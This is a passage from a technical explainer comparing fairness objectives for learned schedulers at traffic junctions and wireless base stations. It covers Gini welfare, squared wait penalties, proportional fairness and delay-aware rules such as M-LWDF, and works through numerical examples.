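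However, the choice can depend on people whose waits it doesn't affect. Suppose a controller can make two drivers wait 6 minutes each, or let one go immediately and make the other wait 10. With the same four weights and two other drivers who don't wait at all, the equal split scores 4.5 and the single long wait scores 5, so the controller splits the waiting. If the other two drivers will wait 20 minutes whatever happens, the scores are 16.5 and 16.25, and the controller makes one driver wait 10 minutes. It is odd that the 20-minute waits should determine a choice that does nothing to shorten them, though one could defend this on the grounds that neither of the first two drivers is now among the worst off. Squared waits favour the equal split in both cases, because each person's penalty depends only on their own wait.

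Rank weights also allow very long waits. With a weight of 0.3 on the longest wait and 0.7/3 on each of the others, another minute for the worst-off person counts about 1.3 times as much as a minute for anyone else. The agent will keep lengthening that person's wait as long as the others gain more than 1.3 minutes in total for each minute added. If the objective squares the waits instead, the required gain rises as the wait grows.

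A larger weight on the longest wait gives the person waiting longest more protection. If that wait gets half of the total weight, saving everyone else one second can justify lengthening it by at most one second, however many other people there are. But Siddique and colleagues make each weight half the previous one. Among 1,001 drivers, the ten with the longest waits would then have 99.9% of the weight, and the other 991 would share about a thousandth, so the objective would behave almost like leximin. To avoid this, a designer with many users has to let the weights fall more slowly.

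### Training an agent on ranked outcomes

Gini weights shift to whoever is currently worst off, which avoids a problem with fixed weights. If designers permanently raise the weights of badly served users in an ordinary sum, the system may start to neglect others. Fan, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, imagine a delivery company whose engineers raise the reward for deliveries to neglected areas and find that the agent then neglects other areas.

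The method of Siddique and colleagues works as follows:

1. After each action, the environment returns a list of rewards, one for each user. At a junction, these can be the negative waiting times for north, east, south and west.
2. A neural network called the critic estimates each user's total future reward. It has a separate output for each user.
3. The algorithm averages these estimates over the starting states of past episodes, ranks the users, and gives the largest weight to the one with the worst expected total.
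4. For each action, it calculates how much better or worse the result was for each user than the critic had predicted. It multiplies these differences by the users' weights and adds them up.
5. If the weighted result is good, the algorithm makes the action more likely. It then repeats the process, and the weights change hands whenever the ranking changes.

Suppose the expected waits are 40 car-minutes for north, 100 for east, 60 for south and 50 for west. If the longest wait gets the largest weight and each weight after that is half the previous one, east gets 0.533, south 0.267, west 0.133 and north 0.067. An action that cuts east's wait by 3 car-minutes and adds 2 to each of the others raises the plain total by 3. But it changes the weighted total by −3 × 0.533 + 2 × 0.467 = −0.67. Because this is an improvement, the agent learns to take the action more often. Once east no longer has the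 longest wait, the largest weight moves to the direction that does.

The critic has to estimate each user's total wait separately because the Gini score of the combined waits can differ from the sum of the scores from each period. With weights of 2/3 on the longer wait and 1/3 on the shorter, waits of (0, 10) on one day and (10, 0) on the next score 6.7 each, or 13.3 in total. The combined waits are (10, 10), which score 10 because the two people have taken turns.

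Steps 1 to 5 apply to two standard training algorithms, A2C and PPO. Siddique and colleagues also adapt a third, DQN, which estimates the value of each action and picks the best. Their version estimates a list of values for each action, one per user, and picks the action whose list has the best Gini score.

### Results at simulated junctions

An early test gives the clearest figures for how much the method changes the mean wait. Weng (2019), in *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, simulated one junction with eight lanes and treated each lane as a user. Averaged over 20 runs, the mean wait was 420.72 simulator time steps with ordinary DQN and 427.05 with the Gini version, an increase of 1.5%. Weng reports that the Gini version spread waits much more evenly across the lanes, but shows this only in a plot. He also gives no measure of variation between runs, so the small difference in the mean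 may be due to chance.

The 2020 experiment by Siddique and colleagues used a similar junction, with two lanes on each of four roads and heavy traffic, but treated the four directions as the users instead of the eight lanes. Green lights lasted ten seconds, with four seconds of yellow at each change. The researchers compared the ordinary and Gini versions of all three training algorithms over 50 runs, and also included a fixed timetable they had optimised in advance.

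All six learned controllers had shorter average waits than the fixed timetable. Each Gini version had a longer average wait than its ordinary counterpart but better Gini scores and less variation between directions, and the Gini version of PPO scored best overall. The same trade-off appeared when traffic varied between morning, afternoon, evening and night. The researchers report these results in plots, without exact waiting times. An agent can thus learn to even out the waits between roads, with what they describe as a limited increase in the average wait.

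The ordinary agents may not have minimised the plain sum of waits. The reward at each step was the negative total waiting time of the cars in each lane. If this means how long each car has waited so far, the ordinary agents were already minimising something close to the sum of squared waits, and the experiment shows what Gini weights add to a nonlinear penalty.

### Remembering who has already waited

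The side-road car shows another complication. Suppose the main road and the side road are the two users, with weights of 2/3 for the worse off and 1/3 for the other. With γ = 0.99 per second, as before, the discounted totals are:

| When the side-road car gets a green light | Main road's total | Side road's total | Plain sum | Gini score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 183 | 0 | 183 | 122 |
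| After 104 seconds | 64 | 65 | 129 | **65** |
| Never | 0 | 100 | **100** | 67 |

An agent that minimises the Gini score therefore plans to stop the main road after 104 seconds, when the two totals are about equal. But if it then looks only at future waiting, it faces the same choice as before and plans to wait another 104 seconds. This repeats indefinitely, so the car never moves.

Decision theorists call this dynamic inconsistency, and Siddique and colleagues give their own example of a plan that is best from the first state but no longer best from the second. They prove that an agent can do without memory by acting at random. In the side-road example, the agent could change the light with about a 0.54% chance each second, which gives the same expected totals as a fixed delay of 104 seconds. The driver would then wait about three minutes on average, with a 4% chance of waiting more than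 ten minutes.

The alternative is to record what each user has received so far. Siddique, Li and Cao (2026) illustrate this in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* with two users who have already received rewards of 10 and 0. One action would add (0, 10) and another (5, 5). With a weight of 0.8 on the smaller amount and 0.2 on the larger, the first action scores 2 and the second 5 if the agent considers only future rewards. Including past rewards, the totals are (10, 10) and (15, 5), so the first action scores 10 and the second 7.

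The paper claims that a policy with this kind of memory can be fairer than any policy without it, but its proof shows only that the policy with memory does at least as well. The 2020 result implies that a policy with memory can't do better than the best randomized policy without it under the objective both papers use, the Gini score of the expected totals. Memory is still useful for an agent that always picks the action with the best estimated score.

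### Choosing the weights after training

*Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies* mainly aims to let people choose the weights after training. The network takes a set of weights as input and learns a suitable policy for each set. An operator could then compare several sets before deciding, rather than picking weights in advance. The researchers tested three versions on a wildlife-conservation problem, a resource-gathering game and an online-advertising problem, with five runs each. All three had higher Gini scores than existing methods. The version that used both memory and random actions had the highest scores in the first two tests, although its results were less even in the resource-gathering game because it also collected more in total.

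In *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026) leave the trained agent unchanged and train a separate critic on records of the agent's behaviour, with some random actions mixed in. Given each user's rewards so far, the critic estimates how much each action would improve the Gini score. When the agent is in use, the program multiplies each action's probability by a factor that rises with this estimate.

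The critic learns from a reward at each step, equal to the change in the Gini score of the totals so far. These rewards add up to the final score, much as per-step penalties add up to a squared wait.

In one test, an agent had to harvest four crops, and fairness meant collecting similar amounts of each. The table shows the results for PPO, averaged over five training runs.

| Controller | Total reward | Smallest crop's reward | Largest crop's reward |
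|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the plain sum | 700 | 0.01 | 700 |
| The same agent, adjusted during use | 804 | 0.03 | 724 |
| Trained on Gini welfare | 483 | 52 | 203 |

The adjustment raised the total by 15%, but the agent still collected almost nothing of the most neglected crop. Training on Gini welfare raised the smallest reward to 52 but reduced the total by 31%. It was also unreliable, since the Gini version of A2C left the smallest reward at zero. The adjusted agents did better in the wildlife problem, where they protected the worse-off species more than any other method.

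The adjustment may have done poorly with crops because it multiplies probabilities that can be very small. Suppose an agent gives a side road a green light 1% of the time. At a moderate strength, the method could multiply the odds of a green light by about seven, which would raise the probability only to about 7%. The original agent rarely acts for starved users, so they may need a much stronger adjustment. Neither 2026 paper tests its method on traffic or queues.

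### Fixed users and passing strangers

These methods need a fixed list of users because the critic has an output for each one. That suits a computer network shared by the same 16 machines, which was another of the 2020 tests, or a lift in a building with regular tenants. Drivers usually pass through a junction only once, so researchers treat each lane or direction as a user instead.

Totalling the waits in each group hides inequality within it. If ten cars from the north wait two minutes each, the total and the Gini score are the same as if nine don't wait and one waits 20 minutes. The signal in the 2020 experiment could create this kind of inequality. Each road had one lane for left turns and another for going straight or turning right, and the two lanes had separate green lights. The controller could have kept left-turning drivers waiting without making their direction the worst off. Weng's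 version would measure this inequality because it treats each lane as a user, but neither version distinguishes between cars in the same lane. With only one queue, the Gini score is just the total, so it doesn't favour first-come-first-served over last-come-first-served.

Using a direction's total wait causes a further problem when some roads are busier than others. If 100 drivers on the main road wait one minute each and one driver on a side road waits 50 minutes, the main road has the larger total, so it gets the larger weight. With weights of 2/3 and 1/3, each minute of the side-road driver's wait counts half as much as a minute on the main road, whereas the linear sum would count them equally. Using the average wait per car would correct this, since the average is 50 minutes on the side road and one minute on the main road.

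A designer could instead rank all the individual drivers at the end of an episode. But each driver's weight would then depend on the waits of people who had not yet arrived, so the agent could not calculate the exact penalty while the driver was waiting. Ranking only the drivers who are waiting now would avoid this, but a lone car on a side road would always rank first and add the same penalty every second, however long it had waited. A convex penalty is much easier to apply to individual drivers because each driver's penalty depends only on that driver's wait.

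Tu, Adulyasak and colleagues (2024), in *Fair Resource Allocation in Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes*, solve part of the problem. Their network receives the proportion of individuals in each condition instead of a list of individuals, so it can handle groups of different sizes. They trained it to schedule replacements for ten ageing machines and then used it for 20 to 100 machines. It performed about as well as networks trained separately for each size. But the same machines are present throughout, unlike cars at a junction, which come and go.

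### Fair chances or fair results?

When waits depend on chance, there are two ways to apply Gini welfare. One averages each person's wait over all the possible outcomes and then calculates the score of those averages. The other calculates the score of each outcome and then averages the scores. Suppose there are two people, with weights of 2/3 on the longer wait and 1/3 on the shorter:

| Plan | Score of the average waits | Average of the scores |
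|---|---|---|
| Both wait 5 minutes | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Both wait 6 minutes | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| A coin toss decides who waits 10 minutes | 5.0 | 6.7 |
| The first person always waits 10 minutes | 6.7 | 6.7 |

The score of the average waits measures how fairly the plan distributes people's chances. It gives the coin toss the same score as two five-minute waits, although one person always ends up waiting ten minutes. The average of the scores measures how fair the results are. It ranks the coin toss below two six-minute waits, but gives it the same score as always making the same person wait.

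Fan and colleagues argue for judging a policy by the welfare of each outcome rather than the welfare of its average rewards, to avoid calling a policy fair when it is unfair in every episode and only evens out on average. In their example, one policy gives two users rewards of either (1, 0) or (0, 1) with equal probability, and another always gives each user slightly less than 0.5. They measure welfare by the geometric mean, which for two users is the square root of the product of their rewards. The first policy's average rewards are (0.5, 0.5), which have a welfare of 0.5, slightly higher than the second policy's. But the first policy's welfare is zero in every episode. The two methods also disagree under Gini welfare with weights of 2/3 on the smaller reward and 1/3 on the larger, because the first policy's average rewards still have a welfare of 0.5 but each of its outcomes has a welfare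 of only 1/3.

Judging results makes it harder to compute a good policy. Fan and colleagues prove that, for the geometric mean, finding a policy arbitrarily close to the best is intractable in general, while the best policy for average rewards can be found efficiently.

*Inference-Time Policy Alignment* takes the opposite position, that only the welfare of average rewards can properly guarantee fair treatment, because the welfare function is nonlinear. The nonlinearity explains why the two measures differ, but not why fairness should concern chances. The paper's method also departs from this position. The instalments that train its critic add up to each episode's Gini score, so the critic learns the average of those scores. Two of the training algorithms from 2020 do aim at fair chances, but the DQN version optimises an average of scores, as Siddique and colleagues acknowledge.

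In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond gave a better argument for considering chances. He was responding to John Harsanyi, who had derived a form of utilitarianism from the assumption that society should choose between risky options as a rational individual would. Diamond compared giving a benefit to one person for certain with tossing a coin to decide which of two people receives it. Under Harsanyi's assumption, if society is indifferent between the two possible winners, it must consider the coin toss equally good. Diamond thought the coin toss was better because it gives the second person a fair chance. His argument is a reason to toss a coin rather than always make the same driver wait, but not a reason to think a coin toss is as good as sharing the wait equally.

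The distinction matters less when the same people return. If two commuters toss a coin on 250 working days a year, each will almost certainly average between four and six minutes a day. Their results over the year are nearly as equal as their chances, so the coin toss scores well on both measures if an episode lasts a year. If an episode lasts a day, it scores well on only one. Strangers who meet at a junction only once have no later tosses to even out their waits.

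### When everyone has the same chances

An agent that minimises the linear sum can already give users fair chances. Tu and colleagues prove this for problems in which all users are identical, draw on the same limited resources and start with the same prospects. In these problems, any policy that minimises the linear sum and treats users interchangeably also has the best possible Gini score for expected outcomes, whatever the weights.

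For waits, the proof uses the fact that a Gini score is never lower than the average wait, because it weights long waits at least as heavily as short ones. Randomly shuffling the users' labels before applying a policy with the lowest possible average wait gives everyone the same expected wait. The Gini score then equals that lowest average, so no policy can have a lower score.

The agent can therefore choose the concentrated plan and draw lots for who waits 20 minutes. Each person's expected wait is then five minutes, so the score is 5.0 with any set of weights, compared with 5.5 for the mixed plan with lots and 6.0 for the even plan. Last-come-first-served also avoids a penalty relative to first-come-first-served. Both rules give every customer in the earlier single-server queue the same expected wait, so they have the same Gini score for expected outcomes.

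Tu and colleagues' theorem does not cover a busy main road and a quiet side road, because their users have different prospects from the start. Gini weights can then change the agent's choice even when the agent considers only chances, as they did for the side-road car.

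## What does proportional fairness from wireless scheduling offer?

To use Gini welfare, a designer has to choose a weight for every rank. Wireless engineers mostly use proportional fairness, an objective that needs no such weights and measures each user's gains and losses as percentages of what that user already has. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Scheduling in Cellular Networks* (2019) lists it among the most widely used scheduling algorithms. However, engineers developed it to share data rates, and applying it carelessly to waiting times favours long waits for a few people.

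### One transmitter, two phones

A base station sends data to mobile phones. In the simplest case, it divides time into short slots and serves one phone in each. Phones with stronger signals can receive more data per slot. Suppose a phone near the station can receive 10 megabits per second and a phone behind a thick wall can receive 1.

A station that maximises total data always serves the phone with the stronger signal. *A Lookback Scheduling Framework for Long-Term Quality-of-Service Over Multiple Cells* (2014) calls this the maximum-rate rule and notes that it makes no effort to serve users fairly. Kushner and Whiting (2002), in *Convergence of Proportional-Fair Sharing Algorithms Under General Conditions*, reject the rule because it starves users with weak signals.

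Max-min has the opposite problem. To give both phones the same rate, the station has to spend ten slots on the weak phone for every slot on the strong one. Each phone then receives 0.91 megabits per second, and the total falls from 10 to 1.8.

Frank Kelly proposed proportional fairness in 1997 for sharing the capacity of communication networks. If x₁ to xₙ are the users' rates, the objective is to maximise

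log x₁ + log x₂ + … + log xₙ.

With two phones, this divides the time equally, so the strong phone receives 5 megabits per second and the weak one 0.5. A small change in a rate x changes its logarithm by the change divided by x, which is the percentage change. An allocation is therefore proportionally fair if no other feasible allocation, y₁ to yₙ, has percentage gains that exceed its percentage losses:

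(y₁ − x₁)/x₁ + (y₂ − x₂)/x₂ + … + (yₙ − xₙ)/xₙ ≤ 0.

If the strong phone had 80% of the time, the rates would be 8 and 0.2. Moving a tenth of the total time to the weak phone would lower the strong phone's rate by 12.5% and raise the weak phone's by 50%, so the change would be worthwhile. At an equal division, the same change would lower the strong phone's rate by 20% and raise the weak phone's by 20%, so there is no reason to make it.

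In *Rate control in communication networks*, Kelly, Maulloo and Tan (1998) show that a large network can reach such an allocation through simple rules. Their algorithms generalise a scheme in which senders raise their rates by steady amounts and cut them in proportion when the network becomes congested. The rates are stable around the proportionally fair optimum.

### Why multiply the rates?

Proportional fairness also maximises the product of the rates, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. For the two phones, the product is 0 under the maximum-rate rule, 0.83 under max-min and 2.5 under proportional fairness.

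In 1950 the mathematician John Nash asked how two people should divide the gains from an agreement. His answer was to maximise the product of their gains over what each would have without an agreement. This is the only solution that satisfies the four conditions he set. Neither person should be able to gain without the other losing, and people in identical positions should get identical results. The solution should also stay the same if options they would not have chosen are removed, or if the units or zero point of either person's utility scale change.

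Massoulié reports in *Structural Properties of Proportional Fairness* (2007) that later work extends the result to any number of network users. Proportional fairness is the only allocation that meets the four conditions, provided each user's utility is linear in their rate. In *A Game Theoretic Framework for Bandwidth Allocation and Pricing in Broadband Networks*, Yaïche, Mazumdar and Rosenberg use Nash's solution to allocate capacity and show that self-interested users can reach that solution.

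The linearity assumption is questionable, since the first half megabit may matter far more to a user than the tenth. Massoulié describes an argument by Kelly that does not need this assumption. Each user knows how much they value a higher rate, but the network lacks this information. Each user therefore chooses a weight for the logarithm of their own rate, and the network maximises the weighted sum. If users choose their weights appropriately, the result maximises total utility.

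In reinforcement learning, the product of n rewards is usually called Nash welfare, and its nth root is the geometric mean that Fan and colleagues use. They point out that rescaling one user's rewards doesn't change the best policy, so designers don't need to tune the scales. For example, measuring the weak phone's rate in kilobits multiplies the product by 1,000 for every division of time, so the equal division still has the largest product. Under a linear sum, the same change of units would give all of the time to the weak phone.

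But this also means proportional fairness does not compensate for a bad signal. If the weak phone could receive only 0.01 megabits per second, the station would still give it half the time, and it would average 0.005 megabits per second.

### A family from the sum to max-min

Mo and Walrand (2000), in *Fair End-to-End Window-Based Congestion Control*, place proportional fairness in a family of objectives that engineers call α-fair. With β for the parameter, since α already denotes the weight on squared waits, the objective is to maximise the sum over all users of

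x^(1−β)/(1−β), or log x when β = 1.

For the two phones, this gives:

| β | Strong phone's share of time | Strong phone's rate | Weak phone's rate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (linear sum) | 100% | 10.00 | 0.00 | 10.00 |
| 0.5 | 91% | 9.09 | 0.09 | 9.18 |
| 1 (proportional fairness) | 50% | 5.00 | 0.50 | 5.50 |
| 2 | 24% | 2.40 | 0.76 | 3.16 |
| No limit (max-min) | 9% | 0.91 | 0.91 | 1.82 |

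The choice of β matters only when the users could receive data at different rates. If both phones could receive 10 megabits per second, every β above 0 would give them 5 each.

In the earlier example with two data links, only user B needed both. Proportional fairness gives A, B and C rates of 8.2, 1.8 and 2.2, while max-min gives them 8, 2 and 2. B gets less under proportional fairness because each megabit for B takes capacity from both A and C. Mo and Walrand describe the choice of a fair allocation in such a network as controversial. Someone can argue for max-min, or object that it lets B use more of the network than anyone else.

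### How the scheduler works

A phone's signal changes as its user moves, so a base station cannot calculate the best division of time in advance. Kushner and Whiting analyse the scheduler that Qualcomm proposed for its High Data Rate system, in which a slot lasts 1.67 milliseconds. They credit the algorithm to David Tse. In each slot, the station serves the phone with the highest ratio

r/R,

where r is the rate the phone could receive now and R is a running average of the rate it has actually received. After the slot, the station updates every phone's average:

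new R = (1 − η) × old R + η × rate just received.

The number η determines how quickly past service loses weight in a phone's average. In every slot where a phone receives nothing, the station multiplies that phone's average by 1 − η.

The table shows six simulated slots with η = 0.1. The achievable rates stay at 10 for the strong phone and 1 for the weak phone, and their averages start at 4 and 0.8, respectively.

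| Slot | Strong phone's average | Strong phone's ratio | Weak phone's average | Weak phone's ratio | Phone served |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 2.50 | 0.80 | 1.25 | Strong |
| 2 | 4.60 | 2.17 | 0.72 | 1.39 | Strong |
| 3 | 5.14 | 1.95 | 0.65 | 1.54 | Strong |
| 4 | 5.63 | 1.78 | 0.58 | 1.71 | Strong |
| 5 | 6.06 | 1.65 | 0.52 | 1.91 | Weak |
| 6 | 5.46 | 1.83 | 0.57 | 1.75 | Strong |

The weak phone's signal never improves, but the ratio of its achievable rate to its average throughput rises from 1.25 to 1.91 because the average falls. The scheduler doesn't measure waiting time, but a phone's priority still grows while it goes without service, much as it would under priority ageing.

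The ratio comes from the sum of logarithms. In each slot, the logarithm of an unserved phone's average falls by about η, while the served phone's changes by about η(r/R − 1). With n phones, the sum therefore changes by about η(r/R − n), so the station raises it most by serving the phone with the highest r/R.

That argument applies only to the next slot. Kushner and Whiting prove that the rule also works in the long run. They add a small constant to each average so that an average of zero does not make the ratio infinite. For small η, the averages settle close to a single point, whatever their starting values, and no other rule achieves a higher sum of logarithms. The main proof assumes that every phone always has data waiting, and an extension covers data that arrives at random.

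The scheduler can also raise everyone's rate by serving phones when their signals are good. Suppose two phones can each receive 10 or 2 megabits per second, with equal probability in each slot. Taking turns regardless of the signal gives each an average of 3. Serving whichever phone has the better signal gives each an average of 4, because at least one can receive 10 in three slots out of four. Viswanath, Tse and Laroia (2002), in *Opportunistic Beamforming Using Dumb Antennas*, call this benefit multiuser diversity. In their simulations, total throughput grew with the number of users, and it grew more when the users were walking than when they stood still, because walking makes the signal vary more.

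### Why it does not limit delay

Phones have to wait for good signals to benefit from them. Bonald notes in *A Score-Based Opportunistic Scheduler for Fading Radio Channels* that file transfers and web browsing tolerate delays to individual packets, which lets a scheduler make phones wait. Voice calls tolerate much less delay.

The only control over delay is η. Viswanath and colleagues link it to the delay the application can accept, because a scheduler that averages over a longer time can wait for a better signal. *A Lookback Scheduling Framework for Long-Term Quality-of-Service Over Multiple Cells* likewise says that a shorter averaging window forces the station to serve each phone more often, and that allowing more delay raises throughput.

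A short window still does not guarantee a short wait. Suppose that two phones can each receive 10 megabits per second and have averages of 5, and that η is 1/1,000, so the window is about 1.67 seconds long. One user then walks into a basement, where the phone can receive only 0.1. Its ratio of current rate to average drops from 2 to 0.02, and the station serves the other phone until the first phone's average has fallen to about a fiftieth of its old value. A phone with better past service therefore waits longer after its signal gets worse. The wait here is about six and a half seconds, and it would be more than a minute with a window ten times as long.

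Kushner and Whiting observe that a new user whose average throughput starts at zero will take slots even when the signal is very poor, so they recommend starting the average near the value it will eventually reach.

A fair share of the rate may also be too small. In the first example, the weak phone receives 0.5 megabits per second while the strong phone downloads a long film. If the weak phone's user is in a video call that produces 0.6 megabits per second, the queue grows by 0.1 megabits every second. After one minute, new data waits 12 seconds, and after ten minutes, it waits two minutes. Giving the weak phone 60% of the time would stop the growth, but the sum of logarithms is highest at 50%.

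Massoulié studies a model in which users arrive at random, each transfer one file, and leave. He proves that under proportional fairness, each user spends a finite time in the system as long as the network has enough capacity for the load. When a queue grows in this model, each additional user adds a logarithm to the sum, so their combined share rises. A longer queue at a single phone adds no logarithm, so it doesn't raise that phone's share. Even in Massoulié's model, the time a user spends in the system can be arbitrarily long, though finite.

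### Putting waiting time into the rule

Around 2000, Matthew Andrews and colleagues at Bell Labs added the missing clock in a rule called modified largest weighted delay first, or M-LWDF. The station serves the phone with the highest value of

b × d × r/m,

where d is the age of the oldest packet waiting for that phone, r is its current achievable rate, and m is the average of its achievable rate. Dividing by m compares the signal with its usual strength. The weight b expresses how urgent the data is. If at most a fraction p of packets may wait longer than a time T, then

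b = −ln(p)/T.

For a voice call in which no more than 1% of packets may wait longer than 0.1 seconds, b is about 46. For a web page in which no more than 10% may wait longer than two seconds, b is about 1.15. When both signals are at their usual strength, a voice packet that has waited 20 milliseconds has the same priority as a web packet that has waited 0.8 seconds. If b and m are constant, this is the generalized cμ rule for squared waits, with a service rate that changes from slot to slot.

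The phone in the basement now does better. Its signal is at 1% of its usual strength, so with equal weights, the station serves it once its oldest packet has waited 100 times as long as the other phone's. If the other phone's packets wait 20 milliseconds, the basement phone's packet waits two seconds, however well the station served that phone earlier.

Andrews and colleagues proved that M-LWDF is throughput-optimal, which means it keeps every queue from growing without limit whenever some rule can. This guarantee concerns capacity and does not ensure that each user's limit T is met. For a server with constant speed, Alexander Stolyar and Kavita Ramanan proved in 2001 that the unmodified rule, which leaves out the signal, makes very long weighted delays as rare as possible in an asymptotic sense.

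Sanjay Shakkottai and Stolyar proposed a steeper version, the exponential rule. Let A be the average of b × d over all phones. The station serves the phone with the highest value of

(r/m) × exp[(b × d − A)/(1 + √A)].

The table compares two phones with equally good signals and shows how many times higher the priority of the longer-waiting phone is.

| Weighted ages, b × d | Under M-LWDF | Under the exponential rule |
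|---|---|---|
| 0.15 and 0.05 | 3.0 | 1.1 |
| 15 and 3 | 5.0 | 20.1 |

When all packets are fresh, their ages barely affect the exponential rule's choice, and it serves the phone with the better signal. Once one phone falls far behind, the age of its packets outweighs almost any difference in signal. Shakkottai and Stolyar proved that this rule is throughput-optimal too.

Neither rule can guarantee a maximum wait. A phone with no signal has an r of zero, so its priority is zero however long its packets have waited. No rule can keep delays short when data arrives faster than the station can send it.

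### Learning to schedule fairly

A learning agent could replace these formulas where a simple ratio is not enough, such as when a station serves several phones at once and their signals interfere. *Learning Based User Scheduling in Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface Assisted Multiuser Downlink* (2022) considers a station that reaches phones with the help of a panel that reflects radio waves in adjustable directions. For each slot, it approximates the sum-of-logarithms objective by dividing each user's current rate by that user's running average and adding up the results. This approximation assumes that one slot changes the averages only slightly.

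The condition matters if a designer uses the slot objective as a reward. An agent that plans ahead could let a phone's average decay almost to zero, then serve it and receive a very large ratio. With η = 0.1 and constant signals, alternating between two phones earns an average of 2.1 per slot. Serving each phone for 50 slots in a row earns about 5.4 per slot, so the agent would learn to make the phones wait.

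A safer reward is the actual change in the sum of logarithms after each slot, with averages that cover the whole episode. These changes add up to the final sum minus the initial one, much as the step-by-step increases in a squared penalty add up to the square of the wait. The agent therefore gains nothing by letting an average collapse before raising it again.

Fan and colleagues avoid the approximation with a method called Welfare Q-learning. The agent records each user's rewards so far and estimates each user's future rewards for every possible action. It then picks the action whose combined totals have the highest Nash welfare. In two simulated environments, this achieved substantially higher Nash welfare than the best weighted sum of rewards. A practical difficulty is that Nash welfare is a product, so it is zero whenever any user has nothing, and (0, 0) and (0, 10) tie. Adding a small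 constant to each total, as Kushner and Whiting do for their averages, would remove the tie.

The objective is still in use. *Adaptive determinantal scheduling with fairness in wireless networks* (2025) defines a scheduler that picks a random set of users to transmit in each slot, and calls it proportionally fair if its selection probabilities maximise the sum of the logarithms of the users' throughputs. Because the logarithm applies to throughputs that depend on these probabilities, the objective measures how fair users' chances are, rather than their results.

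### The logarithm points the wrong way for waits

Maximising the sum of the logarithms of rates makes rates fairer, but minimising the sum of the logarithms of waits makes waits less fair. The logarithm rises steeply at first and then flattens, so each extra megabit matters less to someone who already has many, and each extra minute matters less to someone who has already waited a long time. Mo and Walrand explain that maximising a sum favours smaller rates if the function is concave, like the logarithm, and larger ones if it is convex. Minimising reverses these effects.

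The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the calculation needs log(w + 1) instead of log w. Under this penalty, the first minute of a wait adds 0.69 and the twentieth adds 0.05. The agent would choose (0, 0, 0, 20) over (5, 5, 5, 5), although a linear sum scores them equally.

The side-road car would do even worse than before. Without discounting, stopping the main road makes 20 drivers wait from 1 to 20 seconds, which adds a penalty of log 2 + log 3 + … + log 21, or about 45. The side-road car's penalty reaches that total only after about 5 × 10¹⁹ seconds, more than a hundred times the age of the universe. The agent would therefore leave the car waiting in any realistic episode, even though the linear penalty without discounting gets it a green light.

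Converting waits into rates does not help limit how long people wait for a download, because proportional fairness protects the slowest user less than minimising the plain sum of download times does. A phone that receives x megabits per second needs 1/x seconds for each megabit, and log x equals −log(1/x), so maximising the sum of the logarithms of rates is the same as minimising the sum of the logarithms of these times. In the two-phone example, proportional fairness leads to times of 0.2 and 2 seconds per megabit, while minimising the plain sum of the times (β = 2) leads to 0.42 and 1.32.

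To use the logarithm properly, a designer has to convert each person's wait, w, into a quantity that is better when larger. One way is to choose a reference time D longer than any expected wait and maximise the sum of log(D − w), where D − w is the time each person saves compared with waiting the full time D. The table uses natural logarithms and shows the best plan in each column in bold.

| Plan | Sum of log(w + 1), to minimise | Sum of log(21 − w), to maximise | Sum of log(100 − w), to maximise |
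|---|---|---|---|
| Even (6, 6, 6, 6) | 7.78 | 10.83 | 18.173 |
| Mixed (4, 4, 4, 10) | 7.23 | **10.90** | 18.193 |
| Concentrated (0, 0, 0, 20) | **3.04** | 9.13 | **18.198** |

With D = 21 minutes, the 20-minute wait saves only one minute, and the agent chooses the mixed plan. With D = 100, the longest and shortest waits save 80 and 100 minutes, which differ much less in percentage terms, so the agent chooses the concentrated plan. The even plan is best when D is between 10 and about 14.5 minutes, the mixed plan from there to about 81, and the concentrated plan above that.

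In Nash's terms, D is what people would face if they failed to agree. At a junction, that could be the wait under the old fixed timetable, but drivers on a badly timed road would then have a longer D than the others. The agent would count the same wait as less of a hardship for them, because it would still save them a large share of their old wait.

Maximising the sum of log(D − w) is the same as minimising a convex penalty that becomes infinite as a wait w approaches D. With a small D, the penalty works almost like a hard cap, and an unavoidable long wait, such as the broken-down car's, leaves the sum undefined under every plan. With a very large D, each extra minute adds nearly the same penalty, so the agent is nearly minimising the linear sum of waits.

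## How steep should the penalty be, and who pays for it?

Each of the three plans for four people is best under at least one of the objectives in the earlier sections. The table scores the plans under six of those objectives, with the best score in bold. The Gini weights are 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125. The last row uses a reference time of 21 minutes and is the only row where a higher score is better.

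| Objective | Even (6, 6, 6, 6) | Mixed (4, 4, 4, 10) | Concentrated (0, 0, 0, 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of waits | 24 | 22 | **20** |
| w + αw² at α = 0.1 | 38.4 | **36.8** | 60.0 |
| w + αw² at α = 1 | **168** | 170 | 420 |
| Longest wait | **6** | 10 | 20 |
| Generalized Gini welfare | **6.0** | 7.0 | 10.0 |
| Sum of log(21 − w) | 10.83 | **10.90** | 9.13 |

The people and the plans are the same in every row, so the designer's choice of objective determines whether D waits 6, 10 or 20 minutes. The plain sum is also a choice of penalty, even though it has no weights to set, because it is w + αw² with α set to zero. It selects the plan in which one person does all the waiting.

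The squared penalty, Gini welfare and the logarithm can each select any of the three plans, depending on their settings, so choosing a formula isn't enough to determine the plan. The choice of objective matters only when people's interests conflict, because all six objectives favour a plan that shortens everyone's wait. When interests do conflict, mathematics can't determine which objective is right. Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2012) write in *On the Efficiency-Fairness Trade-off* that the notion of the right objective "can be fairly nebulous".

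α is easier to choose by asking how much worse waiting gets as it goes on. Under w + αw², an extra moment of waiting adds 1 + 2αw times as much to the penalty for someone who has already waited w minutes as for someone who has just arrived. After ten minutes, this ratio is 3 at α = 0.1 and 21 at α = 1. A designer who thinks waiting is twice as bad after ten minutes as at the start should set α to 0.05, which selects the mixed plan.

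### What the majority pays

Moving from the concentrated plan to the even one raises the total wait by 20%, which understates what the majority gives up. The combined wait for A, B and C rises by 18 minutes, while D's falls by 14. Moving to the mixed plan instead raises their combined wait by 12 minutes and reduces D's by 10.

The burden on each person can be small when many people share it. In the side-road example, 20 main-road drivers each wait between 1 and 20 seconds so that one driver who might otherwise wait forever can cross.

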